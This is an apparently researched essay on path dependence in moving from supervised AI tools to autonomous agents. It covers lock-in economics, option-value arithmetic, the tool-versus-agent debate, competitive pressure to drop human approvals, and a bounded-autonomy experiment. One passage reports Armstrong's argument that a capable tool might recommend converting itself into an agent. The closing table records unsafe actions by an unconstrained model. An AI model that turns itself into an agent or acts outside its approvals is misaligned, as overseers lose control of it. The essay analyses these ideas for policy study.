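# Path dependence in the move from supervised AI tools to autonomous agents

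## What path dependence means for AI deployment

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Economists developed the idea by studying typewriter keyboards and railway tracks, where a choice could persist for a century after the reasons for it had disappeared. In AI, tools that answered questions or waited for permission came first, followed by agents that act for hours on their own. There is little direct research on whether that order matters, or for how long.

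Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, went through the change within a few months. In March 2026, its default setting required the user to approve every file it wrote and every command it ran, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Since August 14, an automated check has handled those approvals by default in new sessions on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) recommends this setting for leaving the assistant to work for hours on large tasks.

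### Autonomy as a design choice

Under the old default, Claude Code was a supervised tool, meaning an AI system that advises, or that acts only after a person approves the step. Under the new default, it is an autonomous agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Others use the word "agent" more loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition, with OpenAI emphasizing that an agent completes tasks independently and Anthropic emphasizing that a language model controls its own process.

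A system is bounded if somebody has deliberately limited its tasks, permissions or domain. It is steerable if the people responsible for it can readily redirect, correct or stop it. Neither is the same as supervision. An agent that sorts a single mailbox all night is bounded and autonomous, while a tool with access to a company's whole network is hardly bounded, even if somebody has to approve each action.

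In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that autonomy doesn't simply rise with ability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they distinguish five levels by the user's role. To show that the levels can differ while ability stays the same, they keep the model, tools and computer fixed and ask the agent at every level to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

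| User's role | What the user does | What the agent does with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work | Suggests searches, summarises reports on demand, completes lines of code |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then reads reports while the user analyses data |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, often without a way to take direct control | Plans and does the research, and asks which literature to explore further |
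| Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs a sign-off | Works alone until it needs a password or a yes to the report's format |
| Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | Delivers the finished report, data analysis included |

On the definitions above, the operator has a supervised tool; the consultant, the approver and the observer have autonomous agents; and the collaborator sits on the border. The word "approver" can mislead here. Claude Code's old default was per-action approval, a design in which a person must accept each consequential step before it runs, and Feng and colleagues put a system that has to consult its user before every action low on their scale, however capable it is. Their approver hears from the agent only now and then. (They would also have outside bodies issue certificates that cap an agent's level.)

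Companies already separate ability from permission when they manage staff. An engineer who is able to do a job alone may still need a signature first. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure, built for the oil company ExxonMobil, that extends this practice to AI agents. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, which sets a ceiling. They then decide separately what it may do, given the risk, the reversibility of its actions and who answers for them. One of the company's data-engineering agents runs at a lower level than its abilities would allow. Usage data also provide some evidence that autonomy depends on more than ability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest Claude Code runs nearly doubled in length within three months, and that the rise was smooth across model releases. If ability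 alone drove the rise, one would expect jumps when new models came out.

In practice, operators usually choose how much autonomy an agent has through the harness, the software around the model that passes its commands to other programs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as a harness parameter that operators can adjust for each task, tool and company policy. But *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if reviewers approve actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its settings indicate. Approval also doesn't make an action reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes who authorised an action, such as a deletion, from whether anyone can undo it.

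### How a choice becomes hard to leave

The economic literature on path dependence is largely about why a change that would be easy for one user can be hard for everybody together. Path dependence can therefore matter for AI deployment even if autonomy is a setting that any user who regrets it can change back.

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David named three conditions that hold a choice in place. His example was the typewriter keyboard, but railway gauge, the distance between the rails, shows them more clearly. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, although engineers have mostly preferred a broader one, according to the economic historian Douglas Puffert. George Stephenson took the gauge from a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle where he had worked and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway,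 which opened in 1830 and became the model for many others. A rival team had bid for the Liverpool and Manchester contract with a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches.

David's conditions explain why the accident lasted:

- *Interrelated parts.* Wheels have to fit the track. Railways almost never replace all their track and all their rolling stock at once, so each new piece has to match the old ones, and the gauge outlives every piece of equipment that uses it.
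- *Returns to common use.* A new line gains if its trains can run on to its neighbours' track. This is a case of increasing returns, where each adoption of an option makes it more attractive to the next adopter; the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how such returns can turn a small early lead into a standard.
- *Investments that are hard to reverse.* Track, wagons and trained people are worth much less under another system. They give rise to a switching cost, which for AI means what it costs in money, time and lost skill to change to another system or back to human work.

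When these costs grow large enough, they cause lock-in, a state that is very costly or impossible to leave even if a better one is known. According to the notebook page *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a single adopter will switch only if the present value of the gain exceeds the switching cost. Much of Spain's rail network still uses a different track gauge from France's, and Puffert cites an estimate of $5 billion for converting it.

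Lock-in need not be permanent. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, describes it as entry into a region that a system leaves only when some outside force or shock changes its structure. The railways of the American South escaped lock-in in 1886, when crews took two days to narrow 13,000 miles of track to a width compatible with the rest of the country's. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, argues that a price-fixing cartel made this possible by giving the companies a place to coordinate and a way to earn back the expense. A locked-in system's chance of escape therefore depends both on the switching cost and on whether anybody is in a position to organise the move.

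Applying all of this to AI is an inference. An approval screen has to fit the audit log behind it and the job descriptions of the people who use it, which looks much like the way train wheels have to fit the track. It is much less clear whether the benefits of many people using the same system are nearly as strong for AI as they are for railways.

### Does history change the destination?

*An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005) distinguishes two senses in which history can matter. A process has *outcome dependence* if what happens in one period depends on what happened before. It has *equilibrium dependence* if the long-run distribution of outcomes also depends on the past. Every process with equilibrium dependence also has outcome dependence, but many processes have only outcome dependence.

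Page illustrates this with an urn that starts with one maroon and one brown ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. After three maroon draws the urn holds four maroon balls and one brown, so the chance of a fourth maroon is 4/5. Early draws make later draws of the same colour more likely, and the urn can settle at any mixture. If each draw instead adds a ball of the *opposite* colour, the chance of a fourth maroon after three maroon draws is only 1/5. Past draws still affect every new draw, but this urn always approaches an even mixture.

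Showing that the agents of 2026 have features inherited from earlier chatbots would establish only outcome dependence, since those features might disappear by 2036. Page also gives conditions under which they must disappear. If a process has a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route from every state to every other, its long-run distribution is the same wherever it began. Anyone who holds that a supervised start has permanent effects therefore needs to say which condition fails. Some state may have no way back, because the people who could do the work by hand have gone. Or the rules may change along the way, as when a legislature writes per-action approval into law. Pointing to increasing returns is not enough, because Page shows that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence.

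In the first urn, only the tally of past draws matters, not their order, so Page would not call it path dependent in his strict sense. The claim about AI uses the strict sense, so for it to be true, deploying tools before agents would have to lead to a different outcome than deploying agents before tools.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Even a permanent effect may not be regrettable. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis sort cases into three degrees, according to whether the result is worse than an alternative and whether anybody could have known that. A hypothetical insurer can illustrate all three. In 2024 it buys an AI system that drafts decisions on car-damage claims, and a clerk must approve each payment before it goes out.

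Suppose the supplier offers two screens, one that shows claims one at a time and one that shows them in daily batches. They cost the same and work equally well for catching errors. The insurer chooses the first because the salesman happened to demonstrate it, and ten years later every form and training course is designed around it. This is *first-degree* path dependence, in which an early choice has lasting effects but leaves nobody worse off.

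Suppose instead that by 2028 agents can settle a whole claim, including calls to the garage, better than a clerk using the tool. The insurer's records contain only isolated yes-or-no decisions, which are little use for training or testing an agent on whole cases. A different record format would have been far more useful, but in 2024 nobody had reason to expect that. This is *second-degree* path dependence, because people regret the choice and changing it would be expensive, but it was sensible given what they knew at the time.

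With one fact changed, the example shows *third-degree* path dependence, in which an avoidable error persists. In this version, the insurer's own 2024 trial showed that clerks wave nearly everything through by late afternoon, and that a cap on automatic payments plus random audits would catch more errors for less money, even after switching costs. The clerks still click through approvals because the claims department and the auditors each waited for the other to move first.

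Liebowitz and Margolis think such errors are rare because whoever fixes one stands to profit. Their test is also demanding because it counts the effort of getting everyone to agree as a cost. If bringing the two departments together would use up the whole gain, the insurer has no feasible improvement and the case is no longer third-degree. David objects that this approach judges outcomes by their efficiency and ignores the process that led to them, and that money spent on living with an old mistake is a real loss even when fixing it today would cost more than it saved. His objection seems right for AI, where many of the interesting choices are still open. In 2026, for example, a buyer can still ask about a record format that will look like bad luck in 2028.

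### What might lock in

The insurer's story involves several things that can become hard to change, and one may change without the others. The most visible are *technical designs*, such as record formats, permission systems and the connections between an agent and other software. Another is the supplier's *incentives*, which depend on how it charges. Whatever the software can do, a supplier has a reason to keep clerks involved if it charges for each clerk's licence, and a reason to remove them if it charges for each settled claim.

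Institutions include laws, professional rules and the division of responsibility inside a firm. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) attributes part of their persistence to shared experience, which lets people form matching expectations and coordinate without central direction. If courts, auditors and customers all expect a human signature, a firm that drops it has to persuade all of them to accept the change.

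*Human skills* may be the hardest to change. In David's account of the keyboard, makers could cheaply switch their machines to another layout by the 1890s, but typists could not cheaply retrain, so the machines adapted to the people. With AI, people may adapt to the machines instead. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's model so that a user's benefit from delegating is roughly P(*n*)/C + *rn*, where P is the quality of results, C is the effort they take, and *r* is the gain from each of the *n* other users who delegate. Past some threshold, P falls as errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them, but *rn* keeps growing and can keep everyone delegating. This is a theoretical result, not a measured one. There may also be pressure against lock-in. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists political mobilisation alongside lock-in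 and expects the course of AI to branch and sometimes reverse.

Views of the supervised stage differ on which of these forces wins.

The option-value view is that starting with bounded systems keeps later choices open. It is named after option value, the benefit of being able to decide later, with more information. Its usual policy is staged autonomy, which gradually expands what a system may do alone, with conditions for moving up or down at each step. Autonomy is then "earned rather than granted by default", as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it.

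The convergence view is that competition leads to autonomous agents whatever the starting point. People who hold it can accept that history shapes the route and the timing, because they deny only what Page calls equilibrium dependence, where history also affects the long-run outcome.

The entrenchment view is that the supervised stage has lasting effects on the agents and institutions that follow. Those effects could as easily be good (a habit of keeping records) as bad (a habit of approving without reading).

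## The view that starting with bounded systems keeps options open

An early argument for starting with bounded systems is that people then don't have to get autonomy right on the first attempt. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a small charity that hoped to work out in advance how to give a superhuman AI goals that people could live with. Even if a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked such a theory and found no flaws in it, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

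### Where to put the limit

Karnofsky's alternative is *tool AI*, and his model for it is Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. A tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would maximize some measure, given the available data. The tool then reports that action, its likely effects and the next-best options, while the agent carries the action out. Wherever programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can build a system that only reports its results, and Karnofsky thought this would probably work even for AI far more intelligent than people. He opposed launching a powerful general agent without experiments, and he wanted security measures to stop anybody else from launching an unsafe one.

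He did not expect every system to stay a tool. A tool that needed more data would at first only propose how to collect it. Once this clearly worked as intended, programmers could drop particular steps of human review, one domain at a time, which amounts to staged autonomy.

Claude Code partly supports Karnofsky's picture, since changing a setting can separate choosing an action from carrying it out. But Karnofsky also thought that tools should be the default form of advanced AI, and many Claude Code users now get the agent by default. Because the difference between tool and agent is small, people can restrict a capable system, but anyone who controls the tool can also turn it into an agent with little work.

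In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) doubted that taking advice from a superintelligent tool would be much safer than letting it act. The tool's best plan for curing disease might be a long series of payments, emails and computer commands, which nobody could judge without the tool's own summary. A bad rule for writing summaries could then do as much damage as a bad goal in an agent. One reader replied that Karnofsky probably had a weaker and more transparent tool in mind. If so, the safety comes more from limits on what the tool can do than from restricting it to advice.

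Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes AI services that are each limited to a particular kind of work, such as translation, but need not be supervised. He expects general capability to come from a large collection of these services. One service develops new services, so the collection can grow to cover nearly everything people want done without any single system that does it all. Some services may be agents, but Drexler treats agents as one product among many and does not think progress depends on them.

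Drexler's model contains few prohibitions. It is partly a forecast and partly advice. He argues that a single general agent would offer no compelling value to people who already had AI services. He admits that these services could make dangerous agents easier to build, but by then people would have highly capable services to help them deal with such agents, so they would be much better equipped to make later decisions about agents.

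In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes using law to keep developers away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could still build a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, or a very capable general adviser that takes no actions. They could also combine several such systems, as long as people could follow and control what the combined system was doing. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even without being at fault. Weak, narrow or passive systems could qualify for ordinary liability.

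Aguirre proposes licences in five tiers, in addition to liability. Several require a safety case, a documented argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
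| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Any model above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap |

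The table is less absolute than the essay's call to "close the Gates". A developer who could give the guarantees in tier 3 could go ahead, and countries could agree to lift the cap in tier 4. Aguirre wants to keep that possibility open, as long as the decision follows a global discussion and isn't made by whichever company gets there first.

Some of the systems Aguirre wanted to hold back may already be in use. He classes GPT-4 as strong in generality and OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence. A coding agent of 2026 that works for hours without approvals seems to add strong autonomy, which would put it in tier 3. Applying his plan to such systems would mean withdrawing something people already rely on, which is harder than holding it back before release.

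### The value of deciding later

In the 1970s, economists worked out when it is better to delay an irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analyzed the choice between developing land and preserving it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

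A chapter on cost-benefit analysis, OECD's *Quasi-option value*, illustrates the idea with a forest that its owner could convert to farmland. Preserving the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be very valuable, perhaps for its genetic information, and 60 if it does not. Waiting and then converting it is worth 140 either way. An owner who waits to find out can preserve the forest in the first case and convert it in the second, while converting it today rules out the 320.

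It is tempting to replace the uncertain value with its average and choose on that basis. Henry proved that this leads to irreversible decisions more often than it should, even for people who don't mind risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, confesses that generations of cost-benefit analysts have done it anyway, himself included. If *D* is the later benefit of developing and *P* that of preserving, and E stands for the expected value, the correction is

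E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]).

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, and the second is the result of making the best choice now. The difference, called the option value, is never negative because someone who has information can always ignore it.

The same calculation works for AI agents, although all the numbers here are assumed. Suppose autonomous deployment gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 10 with probability 0.3. Deploying now is then worth

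0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

Suppose instead that people use supervised tools for a while, learn which case they are in, and deploy agents only if the news is good. The average result is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the option value is 3. If delay costs a fifth of the result, waiting is worth

0.8 × 7 = 5.6,

which still beats 4. The numbers could easily favour deployment. With a 0.9 chance of success, deploying now is worth 8 and waiting only 7.2. Arrow and Fisher accepted this kind of result, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out. Irreversibility lowers the value of acting now, but sometimes acting now is still best.

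The example also assumes that deployment is hard to reverse. If people could withdraw agents quickly and without loss, they could deploy them today and stop as soon as problems appeared. Aguirre thinks they could not, because a system is exceedingly difficult to roll back once its abilities have spread. He adds that even a finished but undeployed system creates pressure to use it and may leak.

### Acting on bad news

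The figure of 5.6 depends on people declining to deploy agents if the news is bad. They might go ahead anyway, because their rivals have done so or because they have already spent too much on preparing. Call the probability of this *q*. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 × *q*) = 5.6 − 2.4*q*.

At *q* = 2/3 the value of waiting falls to 4, the same as deploying now. If people are certain to deploy whatever they learn, waiting is worth only 3.2, since they take the same risk later and lose value through the delay. Fisher makes the more general point that information about a project has value only to somebody who can still postpone it.

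For AI, the freedom to decline may depend on many companies and governments at once. The writer Gwern Branwen has objected that competition would turn tools into agents, which amounts to saying that *q* is close to 1. Karnofsky had already answered a similar argument about races for power. He said that a programmer greedy enough to unleash an untested agent would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was to stop such people. That is a fair reply to the Singularity Institute, but it doesn't give anyone the means to do that. Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand *strategic* decisions to AI, even if they automate much else.

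Aguirre has the most specific plan for keeping *q* low. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, and those chips could be built to run a model only while a regulator keeps renewing permission. Governments could then enforce a refusal without inspecting every office that uses AI. But Aguirre also expects the caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms need less of it.

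So the freedom to decline may shrink during the wait. If *q* is 0.3 after a short bounded stage, waiting is worth 4.88. If a longer stage raises *q* to 0.7, waiting is worth 3.92, which is less than deploying now, even before counting losses from the extra delay. People who hold the option-value view therefore have a reason to set up the means of refusal at the start, when those means are easiest to enforce.

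### Learning from the bounded stage

People can act on bad news only if the bounded stage produces some. The OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. In the example, let *k* be the probability that a period with tools reveals the truth about agents. If it reveals nothing, people still face the original gamble, worth 4. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × [*k*(7 − 3*q*) + (1 − *k*) × 4] = 3.2 + 2.4*k*(1 − *q*).

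Waiting is better than deploying now only if *k*(1 − *q*), the chance that people learn the truth and then act on it, is more than 1/3. Because the two chances multiply, moderate doubts about both can make waiting the worse choice. An even chance of one would be enough if the other were certain. With an even chance of each, the product is only 1/4, so waiting is worth 3.8 and deploying now is slightly better.

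How much we can learn during a bounded stage depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish *independent* learning, which doesn't require the irreversible step, from *dependent* learning, which does. For example, biologists can study the medicinal uses of plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. If only development can provide the information, the case for *some* development gets stronger. How much is needed depends on how quickly the information comes, and a single well might be enough.

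It is an empirical question whether supervised use shows how agents behave when nobody approves their actions. If it shows little, option value favours small trials of autonomous agents over a longer period with tools, provided the trials are safe to undo. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, makes a similar distinction. Waiting keeps a company's options open but teaches it nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation, whereas a pilot lets it find out at a limited cost and still decide against full deployment. Karnofsky's plan to drop review steps one at a time has the same structure.

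Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, it is best to adopt it gradually across the economy, typically starting slowly and speeding up. In their model, faster growth in the technology's productivity can be a reason to adopt it *more* slowly if the damage it might do is large and grows in proportion.

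Lessons from tools may also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a stock of safety knowledge, *S*, that changes as AI capability, *F*, increases:

rate of change of *S* = σ(*F*) × *y* − *d* × *S* × (rate of change of *F*).

Here *y* is the research input and σ(*F*) is how much knowledge it yields, which may rise because stronger models help with the research. The last term is the knowledge that stops applying as models improve. If *d* is ln 2, about 0.69, half of the existing knowledge still applies after each one-unit gain in capability.

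A later pause for learning can therefore be better than an earlier one, because it yields more knowledge and less of it becomes outdated before it is needed, although protection is weaker in the meantime. If a pause yields the same amount of knowledge whenever it happens, and all of that knowledge carries over, learning first is best. The option-value view requires conditions close to these, or a bounded stage that keeps producing new lessons as the models improve.

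### The cost of waiting

One objection is that people go without the benefits of agents while they wait. In the chapter *Engineering the future* of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". In the worked example, waiting is justified only if more than 4/7 of the value, about 57%, survives the delay, even with perfect learning and a perfect willingness to act. The loss can be irreversible, since somebody who dies of a disease during the wait gains nothing from a later cure. The OECD chapter raises the same difficulty about climate policy, where postponing expensive controls leaves room to learn but allows more warming.

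Aguirre replies that bounded systems can deliver most of what people want from AI. He notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, is superhuman at its task and used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. He would give such tools to existing biologists and chemists. He also cites the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of extraordinary economic growth without any larger models.

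So far, the only value of tools in the worked example is what people learn from them. Suppose they also produce a value of 1 during the wait. Waiting is then worth 6.6 − 2.4*q*, which is 4.2 even if people are certain to deploy agents afterwards. Waiting now beats immediate deployment for every value of *q* because the value the tools produce makes up for the delay. The result no longer depends on whether anybody learns from them or keeps the freedom to decline.

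How well this reply works depends on what limits the system. A tool that stops for approval at every step cannot work unattended overnight, and Armstrong's early criticism held that agents would be much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments. One of Drexler's services, however, could work overnight within its own domain. The claim that people would lose little is therefore more convincing for bounded systems in general than for supervised tools.

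Aguirre's other reply is that almost everyone still gets the benefits of AGI if people wait until they can build it safely, but they could lose everything if they rush. Raising the possible loss in the example from 10 to 100 makes deploying now worth −23, while waiting with full learning and a free choice is still worth 5.6. The larger loss greatly strengthens the case against immediate deployment, but it also makes the freedom to decline much more important. Waiting is now worth 5.6 − 24*q*, where *q* is the chance of going ahead despite bad news. If *q* is more than about 23%, it would be better never to deploy agents.

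## The view that competition turns tools into agents

On the convergence view, companies will hand work over to autonomous agents whatever they learn from supervised tools, because a company that holds back loses business to one that doesn't. Gwern Branwen argued for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay answering Karnofsky's proposal to keep AI in an advisory role. Branwen thinks agents get more done than tools and also become more intelligent.

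### The slowest step

The first advantage follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person's approval takes up a fraction *h* of a process's total time, speeding up every other step can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision a trading program makes, so a faster program can at most double the speed of the firm's decisions.

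The speedup from removing the person therefore grows as the AI improves. Suppose an approval takes 10 minutes. If the AI needs an hour for its part, dropping the approval cuts the total from 70 minutes to 60, a saving a manager might not bother with. Once the AI needs only one minute, dropping the approval cuts the total from 11 minutes to 1. A firm might then even prefer an AI that is worse in other respects, as long as it can run alone.

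The person may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Branwen, the human's mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI developers. They expect competition to push these companies to hand AI every step that people still do, because each handover speeds up the work more than the last and an early lead could become permanent. People still set the broad research directions and decide whether to release a model, but the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by its agents rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August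 2026.

Anthropic has also studied how long its agents wait for people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, call human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude, the company's AI model, waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast model would make such sessions only 1.25 times as fast, while ending the waits would make them five times as fast.

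This probably overstates the pressure to drop approvals. An agent may be waiting for someone to decide its next task, and its idleness matters little if its user is busy with several others. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A more telling figure from Wilmers and colleagues is that nontechnical staff would need half their working week just to read everything their agents write.

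### Learning by acting

Branwen's second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range, and each test shows only whether one dose is toxic. The system needs on the order of 1,000 tests if somebody else picks the doses at random, but only about 10 if it picks each dose itself, because it can then halve the remaining range every time.

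Choosing computations helps in a similar way, since a system that decides how long to work on each problem can spend more time on the hard ones. Choosing experiments helps too. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in those records.

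A short proof also shows that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose only to answer questions, so it has every option that a tool has and some others. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Branwen admits that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train.

This is a good argument against tools in the narrow sense of systems that learn only from data people give them, but a much weaker one against supervised tools. AlphaGo played its practice games against itself, and a program trained that way could still advise a human player who decides every move. A language model can choose which documents to read and how long to reason, and still need permission before sending an email. Learning is a reason to drop approvals only when a system has to learn from consequential actions in the real world,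 and even then approvals slow learning but don't prevent it.

### From a plan to a loop

A tool that makes plans becomes an agent once somebody adds a loop. The surrounding program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, returns the result to the model and repeats the process until the job is finished. The model can be the same one that wrote plans for people to follow. In Karnofsky's description of a tool, only the last step has to change, from summarizing the best action to executing it.

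This change often happens gradually. A reader of Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* asked how to stop people from turning a tool into an agent through a series of small changes that each look sensible at the time. An owner might let the tool send routine emails, then make small payments, then larger ones. The software itself may not need to change. Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a tool, but Branwen points out that many drivers follow its directions blindly, so its advice changes the traffic, and Google can learn from the result.

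Armstrong's own argument starts with somebody asking a very capable tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources the tool's owner controls. One of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to turn it into an agent with that goal. The AI only has to rank plans for this to happen; despite the post's title, it doesn't have to want anything. A reader objected that a tool instructed to do something limited and then stop would have no reason to create an agent. Armstrong replied that the tool could stop after suggesting a plan that turns it into an agent. But somebody would have to carry out that plan, so the ordinary case, in which an owner adds the loop to save money, seems more important for path dependence.

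If adding the loop takes this little work, the supervised stage lacks the high switching costs that kept railway gauges in place. Changing everything around the software, such as contracts and audits, could still be expensive.

### Two firms

Two hypothetical firms process refunds for online shops using the same AI, which gets 2% of cases wrong. At the first firm, a clerk must approve every refund and catches three-quarters of the errors. The second firm has no approval step. Each uncaught error costs the firm $50.

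| Cost per case | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Clerk's time | $2.00 | none |
| Expected cost of errors | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Total | $3.25 | $2.00 |

The second firm can charge $3 and still make a dollar on each case, while the first would lose 25 cents at that price. So the first firm has to drop its approvals or lose its customers. It doesn't matter how the two firms started, because whatever one firm does, the other can gain by dropping approvals but not by adding them.

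Economists call this a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the rival does. Railway gauge was different, because a new line's best choice depended on its neighbours' track. With a dominant strategy, the starting point affects only how long the change takes. Suppose that each year 30% of the firms that still use approvals drop them, and none goes back. After ten years, just under 3% of firms would still use approvals if all had begun with them, and about 1.4% if only half had, with both shares continuing to fall towards zero.

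Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, analyze a related race, in which firms replace workers with AI. Each automated task saves a firm *s* but removes ℓ of spending from the market because laid-off workers buy less, and all *N* firms share that loss. Tasks get harder to automate at a rate *k* as a firm automates more of them. Each firm automates (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, although all would earn more if they all stopped at (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. For two firms with *s* = 2, ℓ = 1.5 and *k* = 2.5, those shares are 50% and 20%.

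Voluntary restraint fails in this model because each firm gains by breaking any agreement. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the incentive. In the example, the tax would be 0.75.

The refund firms, by contrast, drop approvals to save the clerk's wages, whether or not anybody's spending falls. But in both cases each firm profits from the cheaper choice whatever its rivals do. The model also shows that competition need not lead to full autonomy. The firms in the example stop at 50% because automating one more task would cost more than it saved.

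### What could keep the approver

Approval is worth paying for when it costs less than the errors it prevents. In the refund example, it costs $2 and prevents errors in 1.5% of cases, so it saves the firm money only if each error costs more than about $133.

Liability can raise that cost. Suppose a wrong refund does $500 of harm, but the firm pays only $50 and the shops bear the rest. Approval would cost $2 per case and prevent $7.50 of harm, but both firms would still skip it. If the law made them pay the full $500, both would want a clerk. Car safety changed in a similar way. For decades people treated it as the driver's responsibility, but once they began to hold manufacturers responsible, poor safety engineering no longer made business sense.

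Better AI weakens this remedy. If the AI made a tenth as many errors and the clerk still caught three-quarters of them, an error would have to cost more than $1,300 to justify the clerk. Bastani and Cachon (2025) also show that as AI becomes more reliable, it can become prohibitively expensive to give people enough incentive to oversee it effectively.

Customers could keep the clerk by paying at least $1.25 more per case, provided they could tell a careful check from a rubber stamp. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) offers some evidence of such demand, citing field experiments by Yang and colleagues in which clients relied more on a service, and got more value from it, when a human specialist worked alongside the AI. But a specialist who adds expertise is probably worth more to clients than a clerk who clicks "approve".

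A law that required approvals would remove the second firm's advantage only if it applied to every competitor. If a foreign firm could serve the same shops without a clerk, the cost gap would return. Armies have even less reason to expect a common rule, and Branwen expects rivalry with Russia and China to push the United States toward fully autonomous drones. Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, while the competitive pressure remains. If a law can stop adoption for good, history can change the final outcome. The strict convergence view therefore holds only if such laws eventually fail.

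### Which kind of autonomy

In the refund example, control only adds costs, but some controls may save at least as much as they cost. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (April 2026), Sohail and Haider gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 25 tasks in an application for managing client records. In the bounded version, the model could see only the actions its user had permission to take, software checked each request before it ran, and a person confirmed sensitive jobs. The unconstrained version lacked these three controls but kept the application's own access checks.

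| Result | Bounded | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe actions carried out | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks where a person stepped in | 8 | 0 |
| Time per routine action | About 6.0 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

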